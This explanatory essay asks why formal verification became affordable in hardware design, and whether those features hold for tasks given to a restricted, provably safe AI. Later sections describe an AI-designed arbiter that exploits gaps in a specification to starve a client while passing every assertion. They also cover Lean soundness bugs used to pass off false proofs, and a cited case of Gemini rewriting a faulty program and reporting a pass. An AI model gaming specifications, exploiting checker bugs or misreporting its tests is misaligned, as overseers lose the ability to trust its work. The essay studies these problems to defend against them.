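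Tool vendors sell AI for writing properties. Synopsys' *AI Meets Formal Practical Applications from Industry Leaders* (2026) shows a product that reads the specification, the test plan and the RTL, writes properties and runs the formal tool on them. The product includes a review step, and it adds to a database of examples any high-quality properties that pass. If "passing" only meant that the tool had proved them, this database could fill with properties like p3.

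### What a person still has to confirm

AI-written drafts help most where a mistake can't do any harm. The Synopsys product also suggests helper properties, which are facts about the design that make another proof easier. A bad one only wastes computing time, as with the facts that language models suggest to IC3-style tools, and nobody has to ask whether the architects intended it. The product also generates assumptions, which are riskier because one that is too strict makes proofs succeed more easily. Engineers should therefore check AI-written assumptions first.

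For ordinary assertions, much of the engineer's work shifts from writing them to reading them. At three minutes each, the 140 properties that *ChatSVA* produces for a design would take about seven hours to review. That may be faster than writing them, but an engineer reading them can easily miss a difference like the one between p4 and p5.

A format that is easier to read could help. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) describes an agent that writes SVA from Gherkin, a format that states each requirement as a short scenario in ordinary words. An architect who doesn't know SVA can check the scenario, but someone must still make sure that the SVA means the same thing. The results of Fu, Wang and colleagues suggest that models often get the translation wrong when the timing is complicated.

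Engineers may not have to examine every property separately. A single decision about disabled channels would settle all 31 disputed assertions about the pattern generator. A team could also have several models draft properties independently, use a formal tool to find which drafts conflict, and ask a person only about those. This would miss any mistake all the models share and any requirement the document leaves out.

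For example, two models might draft the arbiter's four-cycle guarantee differently, one counting the tick of the request as the first cycle and the other starting at the next tick. The tool can then produce a run that one draft accepts and the other rejects, in which client 1 raises its request at tick 10 and gets its grant at tick 14. The architect only has to decide whether that grant came in time.

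## Which features of hardware made formal specification affordable?

A hardware architect can usually decide whether a grant at tick 14 came in time. In many other fields, nobody can answer such a question. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the contract verification research company Galois, describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour of their system. A typical client had never thought about the situation.

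### Two explanations

While working at Intel, Harrison gave three reasons why formal verification had spread in hardware but not in most software. Hardware is more modular, because limits on wiring and timing stop designers from connecting everything to everything. Tools can automate more of the proofs. And mistakes have worse consequences, because the manufacturer often can't patch a chip and may have to replace it.

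Dodds (2024), in *Proofs in the Wild*, a talk by a principal scientist at Galois, started from costs and benefits. Proofs and specifications are both hard to write, so most possible projects would cost more than they return. The big successes were in cryptography, operating systems, compilers, cloud services and hardware, which Dodds considers unusually easy to specify. The Galois essay names five marks of a useful formal specification:

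- It is mathematically clean, meaning that fairly simple mathematics can express it.
- People or tools can reason about it easily.
- It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings.
- Designers and users agree on it.
- It stays much the same when the system changes.

Harrison's reasons don't explain where specifications come from, and the five marks don't explain why anyone pays for a proof. Together with the projects at Intel, Arm and elsewhere, they suggest six features that could have made formal specification affordable:

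| Feature | Main effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, clocked behaviour | Cheaper proofs | The arbiter has only 16 possible states |
| Specifications that exist for other reasons | Cheaper specifications | IEEE 754, instruction sets |
| Narrow interfaces that many projects share | Both cheaper | AXI |
| A reference version to compare with | Cheaper specifications | The RTL, when checking a netlist |
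| Late errors that cost far more than early proof | More valuable proofs | The Pentium recall |
| Designers who shape a design for proof | Both cheaper | ST-Ericsson's more uniform designs |

A list drawn from successes can mislead, because failures may have the same features. The test is to look at cases where some of the features are missing.

### Parts of a chip that lack a feature

Most large chips contain some analogue circuitry, for example to regulate voltages or receive radio signals. The factory prints it with the same masks as the digital logic, so a mistake in it can force an equally expensive respin. In SemiWiki's summary of the 2022 survey, analogue flaws were the second most common cause of respins. Yet analogue engineers still rely mostly on simulation, so expensive mistakes are not enough to make formal verification routine.

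The main obstacle is proving that a design meets its specification. An engineer can state precisely that an amplifier must multiply its input by 20, to within 1%, at any temperature from −40 to 125 degrees. But the amplifier's voltages vary continuously and no clock divides its behaviour into steps, so a tool can't explore its states as it can an arbiter's.

Power management is digital and clocked, and mistakes in it are just as expensive, but it has no narrow interface. Switching off one block affects every neighbour that might send it data, as well as the software that asked for the sleep state. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) reported that 81% of chips with more than 80 million gates actively managed power. Changes of power state are among the most common triggers of the bugs listed in published errata. This fits the idea that narrow interfaces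 matter. But such bugs are also hard to find by testing, so the errata can't show that the difficulty of proof is to blame.

Firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip's own processors, is a less useful test because it lacks several of the features at once. It often interacts with many blocks, there is usually no standard for what it should do, and the manufacturer can often update it. But some chips store firmware in permanent memory, and Siemens lists firmware among the reported causes of respins in 2026.

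Hardware can also lose a feature that made it easier to specify formally. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster says that the complex workloads of accelerators introduce non-determinism "that we don't even know how to describe semantically".

### Do FPGA teams use formal methods less?

FPGAs offer a more direct test of whether engineers use formal specification because mistakes are expensive. FPGA engineers write the same kind of RTL and can use the same tools, but they can correct a mistake by loading a new file, so they should have less reason to write specifications and proofs in advance.

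They do use formal methods less. In 2022, 45% of FPGA projects used SVA, compared with 72% of IC/ASIC projects. For property checking, Foster's 2020 chart for FPGAs has no numbers, but its scale ends at 25%, so at most a quarter of projects used it. The chart for IC/ASIC projects shows how much the size of a design matters:

| Projects in 2020 | Average peak number of engineers | Property checking | Formal apps |
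|---|---|---|---|
| IC/ASIC, under 1 million gates | 9.8 | 26% | 19% |
| IC/ASIC, 1 to 80 million gates | 16.6 | 41% | 24% |
| IC/ASIC, over 80 million gates | 33.9 | 55% | 44% |
| FPGA | 8.5 | At most 25% | At most 25% |

Small chips are the fairest comparison with FPGAs because their teams are about the same size. The gap in property checking between the two could be as little as one percentage point, or it could be much bigger. Much of the apparent effect of expensive mistakes may therefore come from size. The two effects are hard to separate completely because small chips probably also use older manufacturing processes with cheaper masks.

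FPGA projects also differ in staffing. In 2022, 22% of them had no verification engineers, according to Payne. Mistakes in FPGAs can also be expensive. Foster's FPGA report, also titled *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, gives the example of military and aerospace equipment, where removing a cover to update an FPGA means validating the whole system again.

Safety rules push FPGA teams towards more verification. Sigasi, citing the 2024 survey, says 63% of FPGA projects followed a safety standard, compared with 44% of IC/ASIC projects. Siemens (2025) promotes equivalence checking on safety grounds for FPGAs in aircraft, cars and nuclear plants, and also as a way to detect malicious logic hidden in a design. In these markets, a proof is valuable even when there is no risk of a respin, because a regulator or customer wants evidence.

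Formal verification has also been growing quickly on FPGAs. The FPGA report gives yearly growth of 10% for property checking and 21% for apps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trends In FPGA Verification Effort And Technology Adoption* gives 21% and 29% for the same survey, so at least one pair of figures is wrong. Both pairs are well above the IC/ASIC growth rates of 4.2% and 6%, though FPGA teams started from a lower level. Reprogramming an FPGA has not become harder, so the growth must have another cause. Foster attributes it to the growing complexity of FPGAs, which meant teams could no longer find enough of the bugs by testing in the lab.

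### When does a proof pay for itself?

The price of a mask set depends on the manufacturing process. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts it at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90- to 45-nanometre generations, over $1 million at 28 nanometres, over $10 million at 7, and approaching $40 million at 3. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for an AI chip, estimates $2 million to $3 million at 28 nanometres.

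Suppose four engineers spend a year on a proof, at $300,000 each including overheads. That costs $1.2 million. If a respin costs only a new set of masks, the proof pays for itself when:

reduction in the chance of a respin × price of the masks > $1.2 million

| Process | Assumed price of masks | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | $0.5 million | Impossible (over 100 percentage points) |
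| 28 nm | $2.5 million | 48 percentage points |
| 7 nm | $10 million | 12 percentage points |
| 3 nm | $40 million | 3 percentage points |

A real respin can cost much more than this, because engineers have to keep working on the chip and the product comes out late. Schirrmeister, Horner and Koelling (2025) say in *10 Tips for First-Pass Silicon Success in AI Chip Development* that a project on an advanced process can easily cost more than $100 million before any respin. Siemens warns that a single respin can wipe out a product cycle. But a fix that changes only the wiring may need only some of the masks.

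The table also overstates the value of proof, because one respin can fix many problems. Suppose that, without the proof, the block would have a 10% chance of containing a bug that forces a respin, and the rest of the chip has an 80% chance. The proof prevents a respin only when the block would have had such a bug and the rest of the chip has none, which is 10% × 20% = 2% of cases. At 3 nanometres that is worth $0.8 million, less than the cost of the proof.

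Most projects are in this position, since only 5% achieve first-silicon success. Some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. For them, a proof saves masks only if it reduces the number of respins.

The calculation is very different for a bug that survives every round and reaches customers. Intel's first proof project for the Pentium 4 divider took two and a half person-years, or $750,000 at the same rate. The Pentium bug had led to a $475 million charge, so the project would pay for itself if it made such a recall 0.16 percentage points less likely. Nobody can measure so small a change, but after 1994 Intel had good reason to believe the project would produce it.

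The history also suggests that recalls mattered more than respins. Intel and AMD began their arithmetic proofs in the 1990s, when masks were far cheaper than they are now. Since the 45-nanometre generation, the price of the most advanced masks has risen roughly a hundredfold, but the use of property checking has grown only slowly. The comparison is rough because most projects don't use the newest process, but if mask prices had a strong effect, property checking should have spread faster.

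Proof can also pay for itself by replacing other work, as in Intel's Core i7 project. At the same rate, the project's twenty person-years cost about $6 million. A normal testing team would have cost about the same, so Intel needed only a small benefit from proof to come out ahead.

### Software that shares some of these features

Most software lacks this economic case. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne cites Microsoft's IronFleet project, which produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. At $300,000 per person-year, that is about $220 a line. Wayne argues that most software only needs to be 95% or 99% correct, and that ordinary testing achieves this much more cheaply. Developers can fix the remaining bugs in updates.

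Common features of programming languages also make proofs harder. In one of Wayne's examples, a program sets a variable `a` to true, calls a function, and then asserts that `a` is still true. The assertion may fail because the function changed `a`, because another part of the program changed it at the same time, or because a second name refers to the same memory. In RTL, a register normally changes only at a clock tick and only by the rule the designer wrote for it. This clocked behaviour makes proofs easier, separately from the limited number of states.

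Still, a few kinds of software have good formal specifications.

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. The specification of CompCert, a verified compiler for C, is essentially that the translation always behaves as the original program requires. This resembles equivalence checking, with each source program as the reference. The specification is short, but it relies on an exact definition of C, and Dodds says one such definition, Cerberus, took several person-years. People also have to guide the proof, because source programs can be any size.

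The Galois essay imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it verifies GCC, a much larger compiler, within a year. Galois thinks this would be absurdly expensive but possible, since people already know how to verify a compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, humanity would fail, because nobody could say exactly what a browser should do. So a program with an unlimited number of states is expensive to verify but may still be possible to specify.

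Cryptographic libraries need a precise public definition before anyone thinks of proving anything, because two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if they follow the same algorithm. A library that departs from the definition soon fails to read other people's messages. Galois has worked on proofs for Amazon's cryptographic library, which Dodds calls a candidate for the most heavily used verified code ever. Amazon can patch this library, so proof can be worthwhile even when mistakes can be fixed later. Proof is more valuable here because so many people depend on the code and a patch can't make a leaked secret private again.

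A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. It offers other programs a narrow interface, and many products can share it. Verifying one takes experts and costs a great deal per line, and Dodds notes that changing a verified system is just as expensive. Verification is affordable mainly because microkernels are small and change slowly.

**Railway interlocking.** An interlocking system sets signals and points so that two trains can't receive conflicting routes, and mistakes can kill people. It has a limited number of signals, points and track sections, and a computerised one updates its outputs in a regular cycle, like a clocked circuit. Rules such as "show green only if the track ahead is free" are similar at every station. Railway engineers already draw up a table of permitted routes for each station, so a tool can fill in a template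 from the table, as a connectivity app does. Signalling companies use model checkers on these systems, and Gunnar Stålmarck, one of the inventors of k-induction, founded a firm that sells them proof tools. Interlocking is probably the best evidence that these features matter more than whether the system is a chip.

Somebody has to pay for a specification before others can benefit from sharing it. Communications of the ACM's *It's the Specification, Stupid!* estimates that eight to ten large specifications for widely used components, such as instruction sets, databases and operating-system kernels, would take 100 to 120 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, they would cost $30 million to $36 million, less than one set of masks at 3 nanometres. The likely obstacle is that thousands of companies would share the benefits, and none has a reason to pay for the others. Arm owns its instruction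 set and earns licence fees from it, so it can recover what it spends on the specification.

### Why PDF failed

Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format for DARPA, a research agency of the US military, and tested the results on millions of cases. The resulting specification neither matched real PDF readers nor settled which files they should accept. Yet PDF seems to have many of the same advantages as hardware. The PDF Association maintains a standard, many programs read the format, and a file is a narrow interface between the program that writes it and the one that reads it. Security flaws in PDF readers also make proof valuable.

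The problem was a lack of agreement about which files were valid. When a file doesn't open, people tend to blame the program reading it, so every such program tries to repair files that break the standard, each slightly differently. Galois found that most files in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Enforcing the written standard would invalidate most of these files, even though people open them every day.

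Hardware makers also disagree sometimes, as Intel's and AMD's differing accounts of SYSRET showed. But an instruction set has only one or a few owners, who can say which side is wrong and often correct the manual or the next chip, as Arm's architects did when their English text and pseudocode conflicted. An existing document therefore makes formal specification easy only if people treat it as binding, or if someone has the authority to settle disputes.

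People can often specify a system's lower-level requirements formally even when they can't do the same for its highest-level goals. Panchekha, a computer scientist, makes this point with a project to verify the software of a neutron therapy machine at the University of Washington. Similarly, chip makers have no formal definition of a good phone chip, but they can define what its adder should return.

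### Did designers shape hardware for proof?

Clocks and modular design make proofs easier, but designers mostly adopted them for other reasons. When ease of proof conflicted with another goal, designers often chose the other goal, as when Intel's Core i7 designers switched off unused clocks to save power. ST-Ericsson did make its designs more uniform to help with proofs, but this also helped the company generate its RTL.

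Software engineers often have to accept similar restrictions for the sake of proof alone. Wayne gives the example of SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that omits features that make programs hard to verify. People disagree about how far to take this. The article in Communications of the ACM recommends writing and checking the specification first, then generating the code from it, but Galois doubts that this would be worth the cost for most systems.

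If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, finite behaviour and designs shaped for proof would matter less, because they mainly save effort on proofs. Galois expects that people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because easier proofs don't help anyone decide what a web browser should do.

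## Do those features hold for tasks that might be given to a restricted AI?

Tasks within computing and mathematics share many of the features that made formal specification practical in hardware design, but tasks that involve cities or human bodies have little in common with it except that mistakes have serious consequences. This matters for a restricted AI because somebody has to turn each of its tasks into a formal specification before the AI can start.

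### An AI without a model of people

Most research on safe AI tries to make a system use people's statements, choices or approval to learn what they want. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call what such a system learns about people a human model, and worry that it makes the system's work harder to check.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs the transport network of a new city. People first try it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the AI has no model of people, it can't easily have tailored the plans to please its reviewers, so a plan that looks good probably is good. But an AI that can predict what its reviewers will approve may have found a plan that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high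 mark weaker evidence of knowledge.

Leaving out human models doesn't make the review fully independent. If engineers adjust the AI each time reviewers reject a plan, the process still favours plans that fool reviewers, though more weakly. Kumar and Garrabrant also expect bugs to do less harm, because an AI that ends up with the wrong goal will find it harder to manipulate people if it knows little about them.

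They concede that it is unclear how to specify complex tasks without human models. People, or systems that don't model people, would have to turn each useful task into a precise one that doesn't depend on human judgement. Chip engineers already do this for adders and bus protocols.

### Answers that come with proofs

Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe AI, wants to restrict which answers people accept from an AI, whatever it knows. People write a specification, and the untrusted AI returns an answer with a proof that the answer meets the specification. A simple program checks the proof, and people use the answer only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that this would work even with a hostile AI, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement.

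They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and want AI to do most of the rest.

AI has become much better at writing code and proofs. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) gave success rates for generating verified code of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in the general-purpose language Rust and 27% in the theorem prover Lean. A proof checker can be written in only about 300 lines of Python. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had formalised a complete proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

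Some correct answers will always lack a proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. Omohundro's scheme still works under this limit because people reject any answer that comes without a proof. They lose some good answers, but the missing proofs don't lead them to accept bad ones.

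### World models

A proof that code computes the right function needs no description of the outside world, but a proof about a drone does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose systems with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
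- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the specification is that a delivery drone must stay at least ten metres from every building. The world model covers where the buildings are, how quickly the drone responds to commands and how strong the wind can get. The verifier proves that the drone will keep that distance on its planned route in any wind the model allows.

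The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

Chip engineers also rely on a world model, in which every wire settles to 0 or 1 before the next clock tick. This model is simple and almost always true because engineers design circuits to fit it, whereas nobody designed the wind or the human body to fit a model.

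People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a range of human behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. A model checker does the same with the arbiter's clients by letting their requests take any value. But the arbiter met its four-cycle deadline only after an engineer assumed that clients keep requesting until they get a grant. Similarly, no transport plan can guarantee short queues if everyone in the city might travel at once. A useful guarantee needs assumptions about passengers, which amount to a small model of human behaviour.

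In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety argument rests on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions help most when people can test them, as they can with assumptions about how a drone responds to wind.

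The idea has gained support as a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that formal tools can analyse and whose errors are measured.

### Six tasks compared

The table rates six possible tasks on the features that helped hardware. The ratings are rough judgements.

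| Task | Finite, clocked | Specification already exists | Narrow, shared interface | Reference version | Costly late errors | Can be designed for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a circuit block | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimise a program in a compiler | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Write a cryptographic routine | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
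| Prove a theorem | No | Mostly | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Plan a city's transport | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Judge whether DNA is harmful | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

Designing a circuit block is a good task for a restricted AI if someone has already defined what the block should do. A standard or a C model defines this for a multiplier, but a new power controller usually has neither.

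For a compiler optimisation, the original program is the specification. Suppose an AI proposes to speed up a C program by replacing x / 8 with x shifted right by three bits. An attempt to prove the two equivalent would fail on negative numbers, because −1 / 8 gives 0 in C while the shift usually gives −1. Verifying a whole compiler takes far more work than checking one such change. In lecture slides from 2018, Sergey puts the verified compiler CompCert at 146,000 lines of specifications and proofs.

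Cryptographic routines match these features best, although an ordinary functional specification doesn't cover information leaked through timing. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) ask more generally how much assurance formal proofs about software give its users.

Mathematics is the clearest case of work that is easy to check, because the statement of a theorem is often short and a program can check even a huge proof. But the program may have bugs. Trail of Bits found one that let Lean accept a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

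Such bugs matter more when an AI has an incentive to find them. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean forum that the community had no clear notion of correctness for proofs from an AI or a crank. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes how Kumar used a bug to pass off a false proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Every reviewer, including the AI model Claude, spotted the trick, but the post's author bets that a false proof will survive such scrutiny within a year. One defence is to check the same proof with several independent programs, ideally including one that is itself verified, such as Kumar's Candle.

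Engineers can specify parts of a transport plan, such as signals that keep trains apart. But whether a poor suburb should get a station before a busy business district is a political choice, and a council may not know what it wants until it sees concrete plans and how voters react.

One part of judging DNA looks more promising, because a DNA synthesiser's input is simply a string written in four letters. A tool could prove that the machine refuses every sequence on a list. Judging whether an unlisted sequence is harmful is harder, because that depends on what it does in the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both tasks and call the first low-hanging fruit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

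### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both the 2023 and 2024 proposals, used the DNA task to argue that formal verification won't protect against the AI threats that matter most. He and Omohundro debated this publicly in 2024.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that proof covered only bugs in the code, not defective transistors or the success of the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission to software.

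He argues that a proof for DNA would require simulating a virus inside a human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of a single very simple cell was at the limit of what researchers could do, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map of just one-millionth of a brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a proof, the buyer of a DNA synthesiser would still have to establish that their machine matched the one the proof described.

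Omohundro replied that he wants an authority, rather than the machine, to judge harm. The authority would approve safe sequences and sign them digitally, and the machine would make only signed sequences. Its hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. This is a good answer because it replaces the hardest task in the table with one much closer to the easiest. But biologists still have to decide what to sign, and the tamper detection still relies on a physical model of the hardware.

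A commenter who discussed chip design largely sided with Dickson. He pointed out that circuits are much simpler than the real world and that designers have an incentive to make them easy to test, "and yet only small parts of designs can be formally verified today". His example was a proof about division that took 7.5 hours of computing. He expected AI safety to depend on testing, as most chip verification does.

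Omohundro answered that such tools search through cases and can't draw on sophisticated theorems. He argued that the engineers who designed the chip must have had reasons to think it would work, and that AI should be able to turn those reasons into a formal proof. He cited estimates that a formal proof is only about four to ten times as long as an informal one.

Intel's experience casts doubt on both arguments. Its proofs covered the whole execution cluster of the Core i7, and its equivalence checks covered entire designs, so "small parts" is too pessimistic. Intel had also combined theorem provers with automatic tools for years, so a lack of sophisticated theorems can't be the only obstacle. AI can formalise an engineer's reasons only if the engineer already knows what the block should do, which was not always clear for the Core i7's microinstructions.

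### When the designer is an optimiser

Omohundro also gave bridges as an example. Engineers have detailed rules for building safe ones, and if someone wrote these rules in Lean, an AI could prove that its design follows them. Another commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse.

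Hardware specifications also leave things out. Intel could reasonably plan proofs for only the most critical properties of the Pentium 4, because its designers were trying to get the others right too. But a powerful optimiser may treat anything the specification leaves out as free to change.

Suppose people give an AI the arbiter's specification, with its five assertions and two assumptions, plus the rule that no client gets grants at two ticks in a row. They ask for the design that uses the least power. Each grant leads to a memory access, which costs power, so the AI looks for a design that makes as few grants as possible. It adds a bit s1 that records whether client 1's current request has already had a grant:

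g1′ = r1 ∧ t1 ∧ ¬s1
s1′ = r1 ∧ (s1 ∨ t1)

Client 2 gets the same logic, and the token changes hands at every tick as before. Now suppose client 1 is a display controller that needs a steady supply of data, so it raises its request at tick 1 and keeps it up:

| Tick | Request r1 | Grant g1, original arbiter | Grant g1, AI's arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
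| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AI's arbiter never serves the display again, yet it satisfies every assertion. The deadline in `a_response` starts only when a request rises, and the display's request rose only once. The display can't withdraw its request and try again, because the assumption `m_hold` requires clients to keep requesting until they get a grant. A human designer probably wouldn't build this circuit, because the arbiter's purpose is to let clients use the memory.

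### Three ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to write a fuller specification. Here, an engineer could start a deadline at every tick when the client is waiting:

```
assert property (r1 && !g1 |-> ##[1:4] g1);
```

The original arbiter passes and the AI's arbiter fails. But the AI could still pass by giving the display one grant every five ticks, instead of one every two as in the original, and the screen might flicker. Someone has to know how much data the screen needs and add that to the specification.

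A complete reference version leaves an AI much less freedom to choose a design's behaviour than a short list of properties does. Chip makers already use synthesis tools, which optimise a circuit without any information about its purpose. These tools are safe to use largely because the RTL normally determines every output at every clock tick, and equivalence checking confirms that the result matches it. Compiler optimisations and cryptographic routines can also be checked against a complete reference version, so they are better tasks for a restricted AI than a new block specified only by a few properties.

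It also helps to avoid open-ended goals such as "the least power". Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. If people had asked for any arbiter that met the assertions and used less than a stated amount of power, the AI might have stopped at an ordinary design. A limited goal like this wouldn't restrain an AI with aims of its own.

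Independent checks are another remedy. An engineer who simulated the AI's arbiter with a real display controller would see the problem almost at once. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument applies here, because an AI that knows nothing about its reviewers can't easily tailor a design to their tests. But simulation wouldn't reliably catch deliberate sabotage. If a circuit misbehaved on just one 64-bit input, a billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding it.

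People can also restrict what the AI can do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proven facts to a library. This rules out many dangers, but also rules out designing arbiters, unless people are willing to build what the AI produces. Hatfield-Dodds considers such restrictions unstable, because a user can ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and ask again. He also doubts that explicit, verified software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best.

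Research suggests that specifications are still the weak point. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, Dougherty and von Hippel (2026) describe asking an early version of Google's Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that the test had passed. Dougherty and von Hippel still think verified AI-written code is achievable, mainly through better ways of finding out what people want and checking that a specification expresses it.

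*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations of ordinary language into formal language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that for robots, small and stable requirements such as speed limits and no-go areas are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction.

### Do specifications contain information about people?

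A restricted AI can learn something about the people who wrote a formal specification from the specification itself. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and that it is hard to specify a transport system without modelling the people who will use it.

Hardware specifications vary a great deal in how much they reveal about people. The rules for adding two numbers reveal almost nothing. A video chip's specification reveals more, because video formats often store colour in less detail than brightness to suit human eyesight. An AI could infer something about our eyes from this, but that would hardly help it deceive an engineer who reviews the chip. A specification for a city's transport would have to include where people live, when they travel and how long they will wait. That information is much closer to what an AI would need to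 predict what those people would approve of.

An AI may learn far more about the outside world from its training than from its tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their theorem-proving AI would see only mathematics and computer science, and so would know little about the outside world. But computer science includes research on how people use software, what mistakes they make and how attackers deceive them. The AI systems that now write proofs are mostly language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. They can be used in Omohundro's scheme, which depends on checking the answers, but not in Kumar and Garrabrant's, which depends on what the AI doesn't know.

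An AI with a model of people could help them write the specification, while a restricted AI would see only the finished version. This would make the restricted AI's answers easier to trust, but the other AI could still write a flawed specification that looked right to its reviewers.
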